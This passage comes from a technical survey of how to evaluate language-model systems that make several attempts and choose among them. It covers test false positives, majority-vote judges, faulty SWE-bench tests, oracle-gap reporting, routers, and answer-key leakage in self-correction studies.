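Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a user should allow if a wrong program does harm. They scored a correct program as 1, a wrong program that passed the tests as a negative penalty, and no passing program as 0, and they ignored the expense of computation. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested this way, and with a large enough penalty it was zero.

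This may seem odd, because the formula says that selected accuracy never falls as N grows. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval helps explain it. They treat 58% of the tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones, and the system stops at the first program that passes. From these figures one can calculate the chance that it stops at each attempt:

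| Attempt | Stops with a correct program | Stops with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |

The first attempt finishes most easy tasks, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where only 37% of accepted programs are correct. The third attempt still raises selected accuracy, but it adds more wrong programs than correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is two. That number falls to one if a wrong program does twice as much harm, and to zero if it does ten times as much.

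If we ignore the computation used, another attempt at a task is generally worth making when the odds that an accepted answer is correct are higher than the ratio of a wrong answer's harm to a correct answer's benefit. With a ceiling of 83%, the odds are nearly 5 to 1, so retrying is worthwhile as long as the harm is less than about five times the benefit. With a ceiling of 32%, the harm must be less than half the benefit.

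Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts varied widely between models when wrong programs were assumed to do less harm. The share of wrong programs rose quickly with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also did not measure how much harm wrong programs do in practice. Their finding that users should stop after a few attempts therefore applies when tests are error-prone and mistakes are harmful, and users would need to work out how often their own tests err and how much harm a wrong program would do.

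### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Iyengar used much of the same data as Stroebl and colleagues and reported a seemingly opposite result. On HumanEval, the false positive rate rose with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between this rate and single-attempt accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models. Iyengar presents the result as a replication, but the two papers divide by different totals to calculate the rate.

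Iyengar's rate is f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus the ceiling. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct program:

| In 1,000 attempts | Weaker model | Stronger model |
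|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs accepted | about 14 | 31 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted (Iyengar) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong (Stroebl and colleagues) | 12% | 3% |

A likely reason f rises is that a strong model's mistakes are subtler. A weak model's wrong program often crashes or outputs nonsense, which almost any test will catch, while a strong model's may fail only on an unusual input. But the strong model makes so few mistakes that its accepted programs are still more reliable than the weak model's.

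The difference matters when someone upgrades a system but keeps the old estimate of f. In this example, using the weaker model's 1.5% for the stronger model would predict one wrong program in about 600 accepted ones, when the true figure is one in 30.

Reward models show a similar effect, but it is easier to correct. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, 9 of the 19 did, as would be expected by chance. A fixed test suite has no passing score to adjust, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

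### When more judges make things worse

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a majority. This raises the ceiling only if it increases t relative to f. Write T₁ and F₁ for the acceptance rates of correct and wrong attempts with one verdict, and T₉ and F₉ for the rates with a majority of nine. The ceiling falls if

F₉/F₁ > T₉/T₁

Adding judges and taking a majority vote helps reject wrong answers that fool only a few judges, but it also makes wrong answers that fool most judges more likely to be accepted. If each of nine judges independently has a 25% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the majority accepts it only about 5% of the time. If each has a 75% chance, the majority accepts it about 95% of the time.

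Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of attempts are correct. Judges always accept 90% of the correct attempts and always reject the other 10%, so extra verdicts don't change which correct attempts are accepted. Among the wrong attempts, 40% have a 5% chance of being accepted by a judge, and the other 60% have a 75% chance. Relying on one verdict lets through 47% of the wrong attempts, while taking the majority of very many verdicts lets through 60%, which lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

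The outcome also depends on how often judges accept correct attempts. If each judge instead had a 60% chance of accepting each correct attempt, a majority vote among many judges would accept all of them, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53% even with the same increase in false positives.

Real judges showed both patterns. Iyengar compared one verdict with a majority of nine, drawing each verdict from a random member of a group of eight judges:

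| Effect of nine verdicts instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Up 5% | Down 25% |
| Acceptance of correct answers | Up 3% | Up 7% |
| Precision ceiling by task | Fell on 61% of tasks | Rose on 86% of tasks |
| Average ceiling | About 72% either way | Rose from 57% to 64% |

On MATH-500, one verdict already accepted 93% of correct answers, so there was little left to gain. It also accepted 51% of wrong answers, many of which most of the judges accepted. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes were less consistent, which explains the gain of up to 4.8 points mentioned earlier.

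Predicting that gain required error rates for individual questions, because judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question. With rates averaged over all of GPQA, the formula predicted a gain of 10 points at 64 attempts, about twice the actual gain. With each question's own rates, measured on a separate set of questions, it predicted 4.6 points.

A panel of different judges provides less information than the same number of independent judges, because its members tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result for a panel of ten judges, which was equivalent to about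 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Unanimous approval by ten such judges is therefore much weaker evidence than unanimous approval by ten independent judges.

### Filtering a single attempt

With N = 1, the formula reduces to tp. A checker can't raise the success rate of a single attempt, because there is nothing else to submit if it rejects that attempt, but it can lower the rate by rejecting correct work.

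Iyengar tested an open agent with 32 billion parameters on 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent resolved 32.5% of them in one attempt. When a language model judged each patch and the system submitted only those rated at least 50% likely to be correct, the rate fell to 25.1% because the filter rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

With one attempt, it was best to ignore the judge. The best fixed passing score was lenient with two attempts and stricter with four or more, since another patch could replace a rejected one. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch, whatever its score, beat every fixed passing score, partly because it never left a task without an answer.

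Filtering a single attempt can still be worthwhile if a wrong patch is harmful and submitting nothing is safe. The 25.1% figure counts a rejected patch as a failure, the same as a wrong submission, but a maintainer who has to find and undo a wrong patch would consider it worse than no patch.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

So far, ground truth has come from an answer key or a better set of tests than the checker uses. Benchmarks have to use their own tests both to accept or reject answers and to score the system, so they count false positives as successes. Measured pass@k for each task is then 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the chance that one sample passes the tests. If the system can never solve a task but the tests accept 1% of its wrong programs, the benchmark will record a pass@100 of about 63%.

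When Li and colleagues examined 50 accepted programs from each of several problem sets, the 60% error rate on APPS, mentioned earlier, proved not to be unusual:

| Problem set | Average tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% |
| APPS | 21 | 60% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 4% |

"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" created the extra CodeContests tests by making small random changes to existing inputs, such as increasing a number or swapping two characters. It kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output. It also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests. These steps nearly eliminated wrong programs from the accepted ones, although another 42% of accepted programs were correct in principle but too slow for the contest's limits.

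These percentages describe accepted programs, so they depend on the model as well as the tests. Li and colleagues used a model with a billion parameters and up to a million attempts per problem, which is close to the worst case. With the same tests, a smaller share of a stronger model's accepted programs would be wrong.

The mistakes that tests miss can be simple. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a program that returned the positive numbers but rounded each one down, so 2.5 became 2. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program meant to sort a list of number words dropped any word that appeared twice.

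Tests for real software have similar gaps. SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed each issue, and developers usually write such tests to confirm their own fix. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an issue in which seaborn, a Python charting library, mishandled missing values when fitting a curve. The test covered only data in which the x and y values were missing together, so a patch that handled the other cases incorrectly still passed.

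Estimates of how many accepted patches are wrong vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study that estimated an average of 7.8% across three systems on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (2026) first added tests for code the original tests did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

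Some of those 2,184 patches may have been correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the new tests were written with knowledge of the original fix. A check of all 500 tasks found 53 with added tests tied to details of the original fix, and the SWE-ABS team revised or removed them before the main evaluation. The 20% figure depends on the team having found every such case.

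### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also require something that isn't in the task description. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns a date field in Django, a web framework. The field crashed when a user entered an enormous year. The task is only to stop the crash, but the test requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0". A patch that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test.

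*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to find tasks with overly strict tests. The models saw each task's description and tests, and rated whether every reasonable fix would pass. Among tasks whose tests had already been assessed, they flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. They then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The top 30 systems on Verified resolved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

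Flagged tasks may have a low success rate because they are harder, rather than because their tests reject correct patches. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests' strict requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches. Of these, 61% now passed, enough to raise some systems' scores by 12 percentage points. But when they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed there too. Some of the 61% may therefore be wrong patches that passed only because the tests were weaker, so the true correction is probably smaller.

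Reviews by software engineers also found many overly strict tests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks, including overly strict tests in 35.5%. These were the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI later audited all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. According to its automated review, 27.4% were broken; according to its human reviewers, 34.1% were. Overly strict tests were among the main causes.

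Adding tests to catch wrong programs can also make a checker reject more correct ones. CodeContests cut its false positives to 4% by expanding its test suite, but Brown and colleagues found that on 35 of the 122 problems they could check, the tests rejected at least one solution that the benchmark lists as correct. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, the new inputs were created by random changes that broke the problem's rules, for example by giving a zero where the description specifies a positive number.

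Retrying helps with a strict test only if some attempts happen to match its hidden requirement. One of a thousand patches might return the required "0-0-0", for example. Pass@1,000 would then count the task as solved, but that patch would prevent the crash no better than hundreds of the rejected ones.

### Tests that change their verdict

Brown and colleagues also found that on 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, running the same tests on the same patch could give different results. Some of these flaky tests occasionally failed even the benchmark's own solution. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The official solutions sort the items before returning them, but some of the model's patches did not, and passed only when the items happened to be in the expected order. Removing all the affected problems gave similar results overall, so flaky tests did not explain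 the rise in coverage to 56% with 250 attempts.

Lucky passes can still have a large effect on an individual task. If every patch has a 2% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 250 passes is over 99%. An evaluator can catch most of these cases with little extra work by rerunning the tests on each accepted patch. A patch with a 2% chance of passing each run has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of passing two more.

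## Measuring and reporting how much of the coverage a selector recovers

A developer can measure how good a selector is by testing it on tasks that have an answer key. The evaluator uses the key, but the selector must never have access to it.

### The fixed-pool procedure

1. Make k attempts at every task and save them. Each task now has a fixed pool.
2. Score every saved attempt with the benchmark's official checker, and keep the results where the selector can't read them.
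3. Calculate coverage and the accuracy of a reference answer, usually the first attempt.
4. Run the selector on each pool and record which attempt it submits.
5. Look up the score of each submitted attempt. Count the tasks the selector fixed, where the reference was wrong and the submission right, and those it spoiled, where the reference was right and the submission wrong.

Fixing the pools makes comparisons fair, because every selector chooses from the same attempts. It also lets an evaluator correct a grading mistake without running the models again. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) regraded the saved outputs after finding that faulty software for reading answers had misjudged one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

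All the counts depend on the official checker, which may be more lenient than a user. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three software projects to review patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and reported that many would not be merged.

A task is recoverable if the reference answer is wrong but another attempt in the pool is right. The captured share is the share of recoverable tasks that the selector fixes. The harm rate is the share of tasks with a right reference answer that the selector spoils. Then

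net gain = (recoverable share × captured share) − (reference accuracy × harm rate)

Suppose the first attempt is right on 60 of 100 tasks, and 20 of the other 40 are recoverable. A selector that captures half of the recoverable tasks fixes 10. If its harm rate is 5%, it also gets 3 of the original 60 wrong, so the net gain is 7. When the reference is one of the attempts in the pool, as it is here, the recoverable share equals the oracle gap. The gap is therefore 20 points, and the selector has closed 7/20, or 35%, of it.

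### Four selectors on LiveCodeBench

Hu applied this procedure to Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba, on LiveCodeBench. The model made three pools of five attempts at each programming task. The comparison covers the 2,888 pools for which every selector had a result. The first attempt was right in 2,089 of them, and another 339 were recoverable.

| What chose the program | Solved | Fixed | Spoiled | Share of the gap closed |
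|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | 72.33% | – | – | 0% |
| A smaller model from another family | 74.31% | 175 | 118 | 17% |
| Tests written by a model | 75.03% | 80 | 2 | 23% |
| A model from the same family | 75.83% | 199 | 98 | 30% |
| Public tests supplied with the task | 80.47% | 235 | 0 | 69% |
| The official checker (any of five) | 84.07% | 339 | 0 | 100% |

The gap is 84.07 − 72.33 = 11.74 points, and the same-family model gained 3.50 points, or 30% of it. The model captured 58.7% of the recoverable pools, which added 11.74% × 58.7% = 6.89 points. Its harm rate was 4.69%, so it lost 72.33% × 4.69% = 3.39 points, about half of that gain, by replacing right answers with wrong ones. The identity therefore gives a net gain of 6.89 − 3.39 = 3.50 points.

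The model-written tests had a similar net gain. The 0.80-point difference between the two selectors could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.38 to 2.01. But with the tests, almost every task that worked before still worked, so someone replacing a system that people already rely on might prefer them.

The model-written tests did little harm partly because they rarely changed which program the system submitted. A model wrote usable tests for 77% of pools, and at least one program passed them in only 36%. In the remaining pools, the system submitted the first attempt. The tests were also inaccurate, matching the official checker's verdict on 53% of the programs, compared with 93% for the public tests.

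A user whose tasks come with example tests can expect roughly 80.47%, and a user without them roughly 75% or 76%. Hu treats the public-test figure as an upper bound because only 50 tasks were checked for overlap between the public and official tests. If the two sets overlap, the selector had access to part of the official checker.

The counts can also expose faulty scores. One of the 80 pools that the model-written tests fixed should have been unrecoverable by any selector, because the saved scores listed all five of its programs as failures. The official checker passed the submitted program when run again, and Hu traced the conflict to timeouts and errors in the test software.

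*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the share of the gap closed "oracle-gap recovery" and uses it to decide what to improve. A better selector would help most when the gap is large and recovery is low. Once recovery is high, further progress has to come from better attempts. By this standard, a LiveCodeBench user without tests should work on the selector, while a user with public tests has less to gain from that.

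### Why GPQA-Diamond left little to gain

Hu repeated the experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, again with three pools of five attempts per question. The first attempt was right in 283 of the 594 pools. Coverage, the number of pools with at least one right attempt, was 301, so only 18 pools, or 3.03%, were recoverable. In 88% of pools, all five attempts gave the same letter, so the choice of attempt made no difference.

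The same-family model fixed 5 wrong answers but turned 15 correct answers into wrong ones, for a net loss of 1.68 points. The smaller model from another family fixed 6 and made 20 wrong. A majority vote also got 10 fewer answers right than the first attempt.

On GPQA-Diamond, the same-family model's harm rate was 5.3%, close to its rate on LiveCodeBench. But for each wrong answer it could fix, there were about 6 right answers it could spoil on LiveCodeBench and 16 on GPQA-Diamond. A selector fixes more answers than it spoils only if the ratio of its captured share to its harm rate exceeds this number. The same-family model's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 12.5, which would have been too low on GPQA-Diamond.

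The gap on a benchmark can vary with the model and how it is sampled. A weaker Qwen model had an even smaller gap, 0.67%, because in 94% of its pools every answer was the same letter. Sampling with more variety could widen the gap, but on multiple-choice questions much of the extra coverage may come from guessing.

A selector's measured gain also depends on the baseline. On hard MATH problems, Hu tested a vote that treats equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same. It gained 6.00 points over the first attempt but 4.67 over an ordinary majority vote. Compared with the ordinary vote, the same-family model fixed 17 answers and spoiled 41. Comparing a selector only with the first attempt would credit it with gains that a simple vote also provides.

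### Pools drawn from several models

A pool can also contain one attempt from each of several models. The natural reference is then the best single model, which the evaluator should pick using separate tasks.

A second model can only help on questions that it gets right and the first model gets wrong, so the most it can add depends on how accurate both are. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) uses this to limit how much any selector can gain over the better model. With two models that are each right 75% of the time, a selector could gain up to 25 points. The limit is 20 points if their accuracies are 80% and 70%, and 10 points if they are 90% and 60%.

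Actual gains are usually well below the limit because models tend to fail on the same questions. Iyengar calculated that mixing attempts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH would add 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

Chen measured coverage for much larger pools:

| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Best single model | At least one model right |
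|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

Random guessing would also produce the 100%, so it is not evidence that the models jointly know all the answers. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, all of them would miss a given question only about once in three million times. Chen therefore removed the options from 79 of the questions, asked for written answers and had five models grade them. No model was right on 10 of the 79 questions, or 12.7%. The 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 22%, because there were so few questions.

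To avoid running every model in such a pool, some systems use a router, which reads the question and picks one model to answer it. A router has less information than a selector because it chooses before there are any answers to compare. On a pool of 15 models, Chen's first router scored 90.6% on questions kept for testing, against 90.1% for the best single model. This closed about 9% of the gap, with an interval from −67% to 50%. Three more elaborate routers did no better. One of them, a language model given a summary of each model's strengths, chose the same model every time.

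Hu reports a much better result on hard MATH problems, where a router raised accuracy from a default model's 46.8% to 58.8%, and the limit was 60.0%. The router recovered 91% of the gap between the default model and the limit, but if another model in the pool was better overall, a router could have made much of this gain by always choosing that model.

An unsuccessful router doesn't prove that the gap can't be closed because, as *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out, the failure applies only to the kinds of router and information tried. The paper recommends reporting the oracle gap and the router's gain separately, so that readers can tell a poor router from a pool where even perfect selection would gain nothing.

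Voting across models also needs a fair baseline. Chen tested majority voting in all 455 groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the vote scored below the group's best member, by 10 points on a hard benchmark and 2 on an easier mix. Two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three attempts by the best one. The second comparison is more informative for a buyer because both options use three attempts.

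### Gaps that come from luck

Suppose five identical models each have an independent 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If each makes one attempt, at least one is right on 97% of questions, which is 47 points above the accuracy of any single model. A selector that reads the five answers could close some of that gap, but a router choosing a model in advance could not, because the models are identical and nobody can predict which will be right.

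Making more attempts with each model reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five copies of a model that reads images and text, using the same data and changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. Each copy made 16 attempts at each of 240 geometry problems. Its score was Cover@0.1, the share of problems it got right in at least 10% of attempts, which here meant at least two of the 16. Picking the best copy for each problem appeared to beat the best single copy by 11.3 points.

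To find out how much of this was luck, they randomly split the 80 results for each problem into five groups of 16. The groups had no real differences, yet picking the best group for each problem still produced an average gap of 9.6 points. In a second check, they picked the best copy using eight of each copy's attempts and scored it on its other eight, and the gap fell to 2.0 points.

A simple calculation reproduces the effect. If all five copies have a true success rate of 6% on some problem, which is below the threshold, each has a 25% chance of getting two or more of 16 attempts right by luck. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 76%, and the problem then seems to have a specialist.

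The remaining difference, 11.3 against 9.6, was not statistically significant, but the test could have missed a small real advantage. In simulations, it detected a true gap of about 5 points only half the time. Cakiroglu and colleagues did find specialists when they trained copies more intensively on two different datasets. The gap was then 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 from random dealing.

Other studies have used repeated runs to check how much of a gap is real:

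- *VidRouteBench* (2026), which chooses a video-generation setup for each prompt, kept 47% of its gap when it chose on one run and scored on another.
- *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026), which selects among candidate actions in a simulator, saw an apparent gain of 7.1 points shrink to 1.4 in a similar check.
- *The Routing Plateau* (2026) had nine different models answer each question ten times and used their majority verdicts. Most of its gap, 14.3 points above the best router, survived.

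These results suggest that luck accounts for most of the gap among near-copies of one model and much less of it among distinct models. One attempt per model isn't enough to tell which case applies, so a claim that models have different strengths needs a second, independent set of attempts.

### Tasks that no system solved

Iyengar combined the official results of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified, with one result per system for each issue. Together they resolved all but 26 of the 500 issues, so the pool's coverage was 94.8%. Another 41 issues were resolved by at most eight systems each.

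The 94.8% is the combined coverage of a pool of systems, not the pass@175 of any one system. According to SWE-bench, its leaderboard includes both simple agents and systems that make several attempts and review them, so one "attempt" in the pool may already be a selector's output. The systems also span several generations of models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% by itself in 2026, 0.9 points below the pool's coverage.

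The 26 issues also do not mark a limit on what AI can do, because some of them may have no fair solution. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined by hand 40 of the 85 issues that the top five systems of the time had all failed. They judged 14 of the 40 invalid, using a deliberately strict standard. The OpenAI audit described earlier found serious faults in most of the difficult tasks it covered. Neither review covered Iyengar's list as such, so the number of faulty tasks among the 26 is unknown.

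Faulty tasks can also make coverage too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. In a pool of 175 systems, a task like this counts as solved if even one system remembers the missing detail and passes the tests.

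### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a result based on several attempts:

- Pass@1, coverage and selected accuracy, calculated from the same pools at the same k.
- A simple baseline. This should be a majority vote if software can compare the answers, and otherwise a random choice from the pool. The selector in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* scored 1.66 points below random choice.
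- The number of answers submitted per task.
- Everything the selector could see, including any tests, and the data used to tune it.
- The tasks included. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that its scores use 484 of the 500 issues, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.
- The total cost per task, with attempts and checking listed separately.
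- The numbers fixed and spoiled, with a confidence interval for the net gain.

Checking can use more compute than its benefit justifies. Iyengar counted each call to a judge as equal to one attempt and compared ways of using a fixed budget on MATH-500. On average, accuracy was 1.69 points below the best plan with nine verdicts per attempt and 0.10 points below with one. Hu did not recalculate compute use for the final LiveCodeBench comparison, so it doesn't show whether the selectors' compute would have helped more if used for additional attempts.

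The confidence interval should take account of the fact that both scores come from the same tasks. If a selector fixes F tasks and spoils S out of n, the standard error of its net gain is approximately

√(F + S − (F − S)²/n) / n

For the same-family model on LiveCodeBench, the formula gives 0.59 points, or a 95% margin of about 1.2. Treating the two accuracies as coming from unrelated sets of tasks would nearly double the margin to 2.3. Hu's interval, from 2.26 to 4.73 points, is slightly wider than the formula's because it accounts for the three pools made from each task. An evaluator with several pools per task should do the same by resampling whole tasks.

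Here is a completed report for an imaginary system that answers mathematics questions:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks and attempts | 400 questions, 8 attempts each, none excluded |
| Pass@1 | 60.6% (average of all 3,200 attempts) |
| First attempt | 61.0% (244 questions) |
| Coverage at k = 8 | 82.0% (328 questions, of which 84 recoverable) |
| Majority vote of 8 | 67.0% |
| Selected accuracy at k = 8 | 71.0% (284 questions) |
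| Fixed and spoiled | 50 and 10 |
| Captured share and harm rate | 59.5% and 4.1% |
| Net gain over first attempt | 10.0 points (95% interval 6.3 to 13.7) |
| Share of the gap closed | 48% |
| Answers submitted | One per question |
| What the selector saw | The question and 8 solutions; its prompt was tuned on 100 other questions |
| Cost per question | $0.40 for attempts and $0.16 for judging |
| Majority vote at equal cost | 67.5% with 11 attempts ($0.55) |

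A single attempt costs $0.05 here, so the selector adds $0.51 per question, or $204 in total, for 40 more right answers, about $5 each. The 11-attempt vote adds $200 for 26 more right answers, or nearly $8 each.

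## Finding hidden use of the answer key in published results

A result can depend on the answer key even if the system never reads an answer from it. The surrounding software may use the key to decide when to stop, which attempts to repair, or which attempt to count. To audit a claim, a reader has to find out what information the system and its software had during the run, and what the score would be without any information a user would lack.

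### When the key decides when to stop

In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and then answers again. In 2023, papers on two such methods, RCI and Reflexion, reported large gains on reasoning questions. RCI improved accuracy by about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced these gains from self-correction to the answer key. The software compared each answer with the key, stopped if the answer was right, and otherwise had the model review it and try again.

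They ran the procedure both ways, with up to two rounds of review. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer:

| Model and questions | First answer | After review, with the key | After review, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
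| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The scores with the answer key measure coverage. A question counts as solved if any of the first three answers is right, and the loop stops at the first right answer, so the model can't change it to a wrong one. The scores without the key measure the accuracy of the model's final answer. For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, the two scores differ by 48 points.

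Guessing could account for most of the gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Someone who knew only that the first answer was wrong could try two of the other four options and find the right one half the time. That would raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the loop's 89.7%.

Huang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy without the answer key to the models' inability to judge their own reasoning. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to calculate how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When the researchers prompted it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and changed to a wrong answer.

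That request implies there is a problem, so they also tried more neutral wording with two other models. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-4-Turbo's fell only from 91.5% to 90.0%, or three questions out of 200. For the strongest model, then, the evidence shows no benefit from review, but no serious harm either.

A review can also seem to help because it contains instructions that the first request left out. In one earlier experiment, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first request didn't make clear that all of them were required. The review asked for the missing words, and the share of words included rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first request, the model included 81.8% without a review. Adding the review lowered the share to 75.1%.

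An auditor who has the run logs can look for signs that the answer key was used to decide when to stop. If it was, every run that stopped early will have ended with a right answer, and every failure will have used the full budget. A model that decides for itself when to stop will also stop early on some wrong answers. A proof checker would leave the same pattern as a key, so the pattern is most useful as evidence on tasks without one. It is weaker evidence if no right answers were changed to wrong ones, since in Hu's comparison, revision using public tests corrected 235 answers and made none wrong.

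### Whether newer models can correct themselves

Self-correction has a better chance of working in programming, where a model can run its program as well as reread it. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) first let four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repair their programs using the benchmark's own tests. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with 35 times as many tests, two rounds of repair raised GPT-4o's score from 76.5% to 83.1% and Claude's from 77.0% to 86.0%.

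They argue that such gains don't measure a model's ability to debug its own work, because programmers rarely have ready-made tests for each piece of code. When the models wrote their own tests, repair showed promise on harder problems from LiveCodeBench but worked poorly on the easier ones in HumanEval and MBPP, because a test with the wrong expected output makes a correct program look faulty. Results were better on both kinds of problem when the model tracked the values of variables as the program ran instead of comparing the final output with a test.

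In a more recent experiment, *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much test quality matters, using Alibaba's open model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified. One copy of the model wrote a test for each bug without seeing any attempted fix. A second copy wrote a patch, ran it against that test and could revise the patch up to five times, but could not change the test. The official tests stayed hidden until the end.

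| Who wrote the patch | Who wrote the test | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | Nobody | 61.2% |
| Original Qwen | Original Qwen | 57.3% |
| Original Qwen | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| Qwen trained to repair | Nobody | 68.3% |
| Qwen trained to repair | Qwen trained to write tests | 72.6% |

Without extra training, the model did worse with its own tests than with none. Only 22.2% of its tests both failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix. Training raised that share to 62.2%.

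The last row shows a gain of 11.4 points over the original 61.2%, without using a key during the run. Training the repair model accounts for 7.1 of those points and the tests for 4.3, but the tests also require extra computation. Tao and colleagues note that they did not compare systems at equal compute, so it is unclear whether spending the same computation on independent patches and a good selector would have done as well.

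One of their examples shows how feedback can help. A Django function was supposed to reject an argument unless it had the right type. The first patch checked the type only if the argument wasn't empty, so the function still accepted an empty list. The separately written test included an empty list, so the patch failed and the model corrected the condition. If the model had written both the patch and the test in the same run, it could easily have overlooked empty lists in both.

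These experiments concern software, and they don't show that a model can improve a mathematical answer just by rereading it. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can sometimes judge its own mathematics well enough to choose among its attempts, although their system checked each attempt 50 times.

### Hidden tests that feed back into the run

A benchmark's hidden tests are a kind of answer key. Telling an agent whether its answer passed can leak information from them, even if the agent never sees the tests themselves.

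Chen, Tao and colleagues describe a leak of this kind in Reflexion's programming experiments. The model repaired programs using tests it had written, but the software checked each program against the hidden tests before the repair. Such a check can protect a correct program from a harmful repair, just as the answer key protected GPT-3.5's right answers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) instead write in *AI Agents That Matter* that Reflexion tried again when a program failed the example tests in the problem description. To learn which account fits a particular score, a reader would have to examine the code that produced it.

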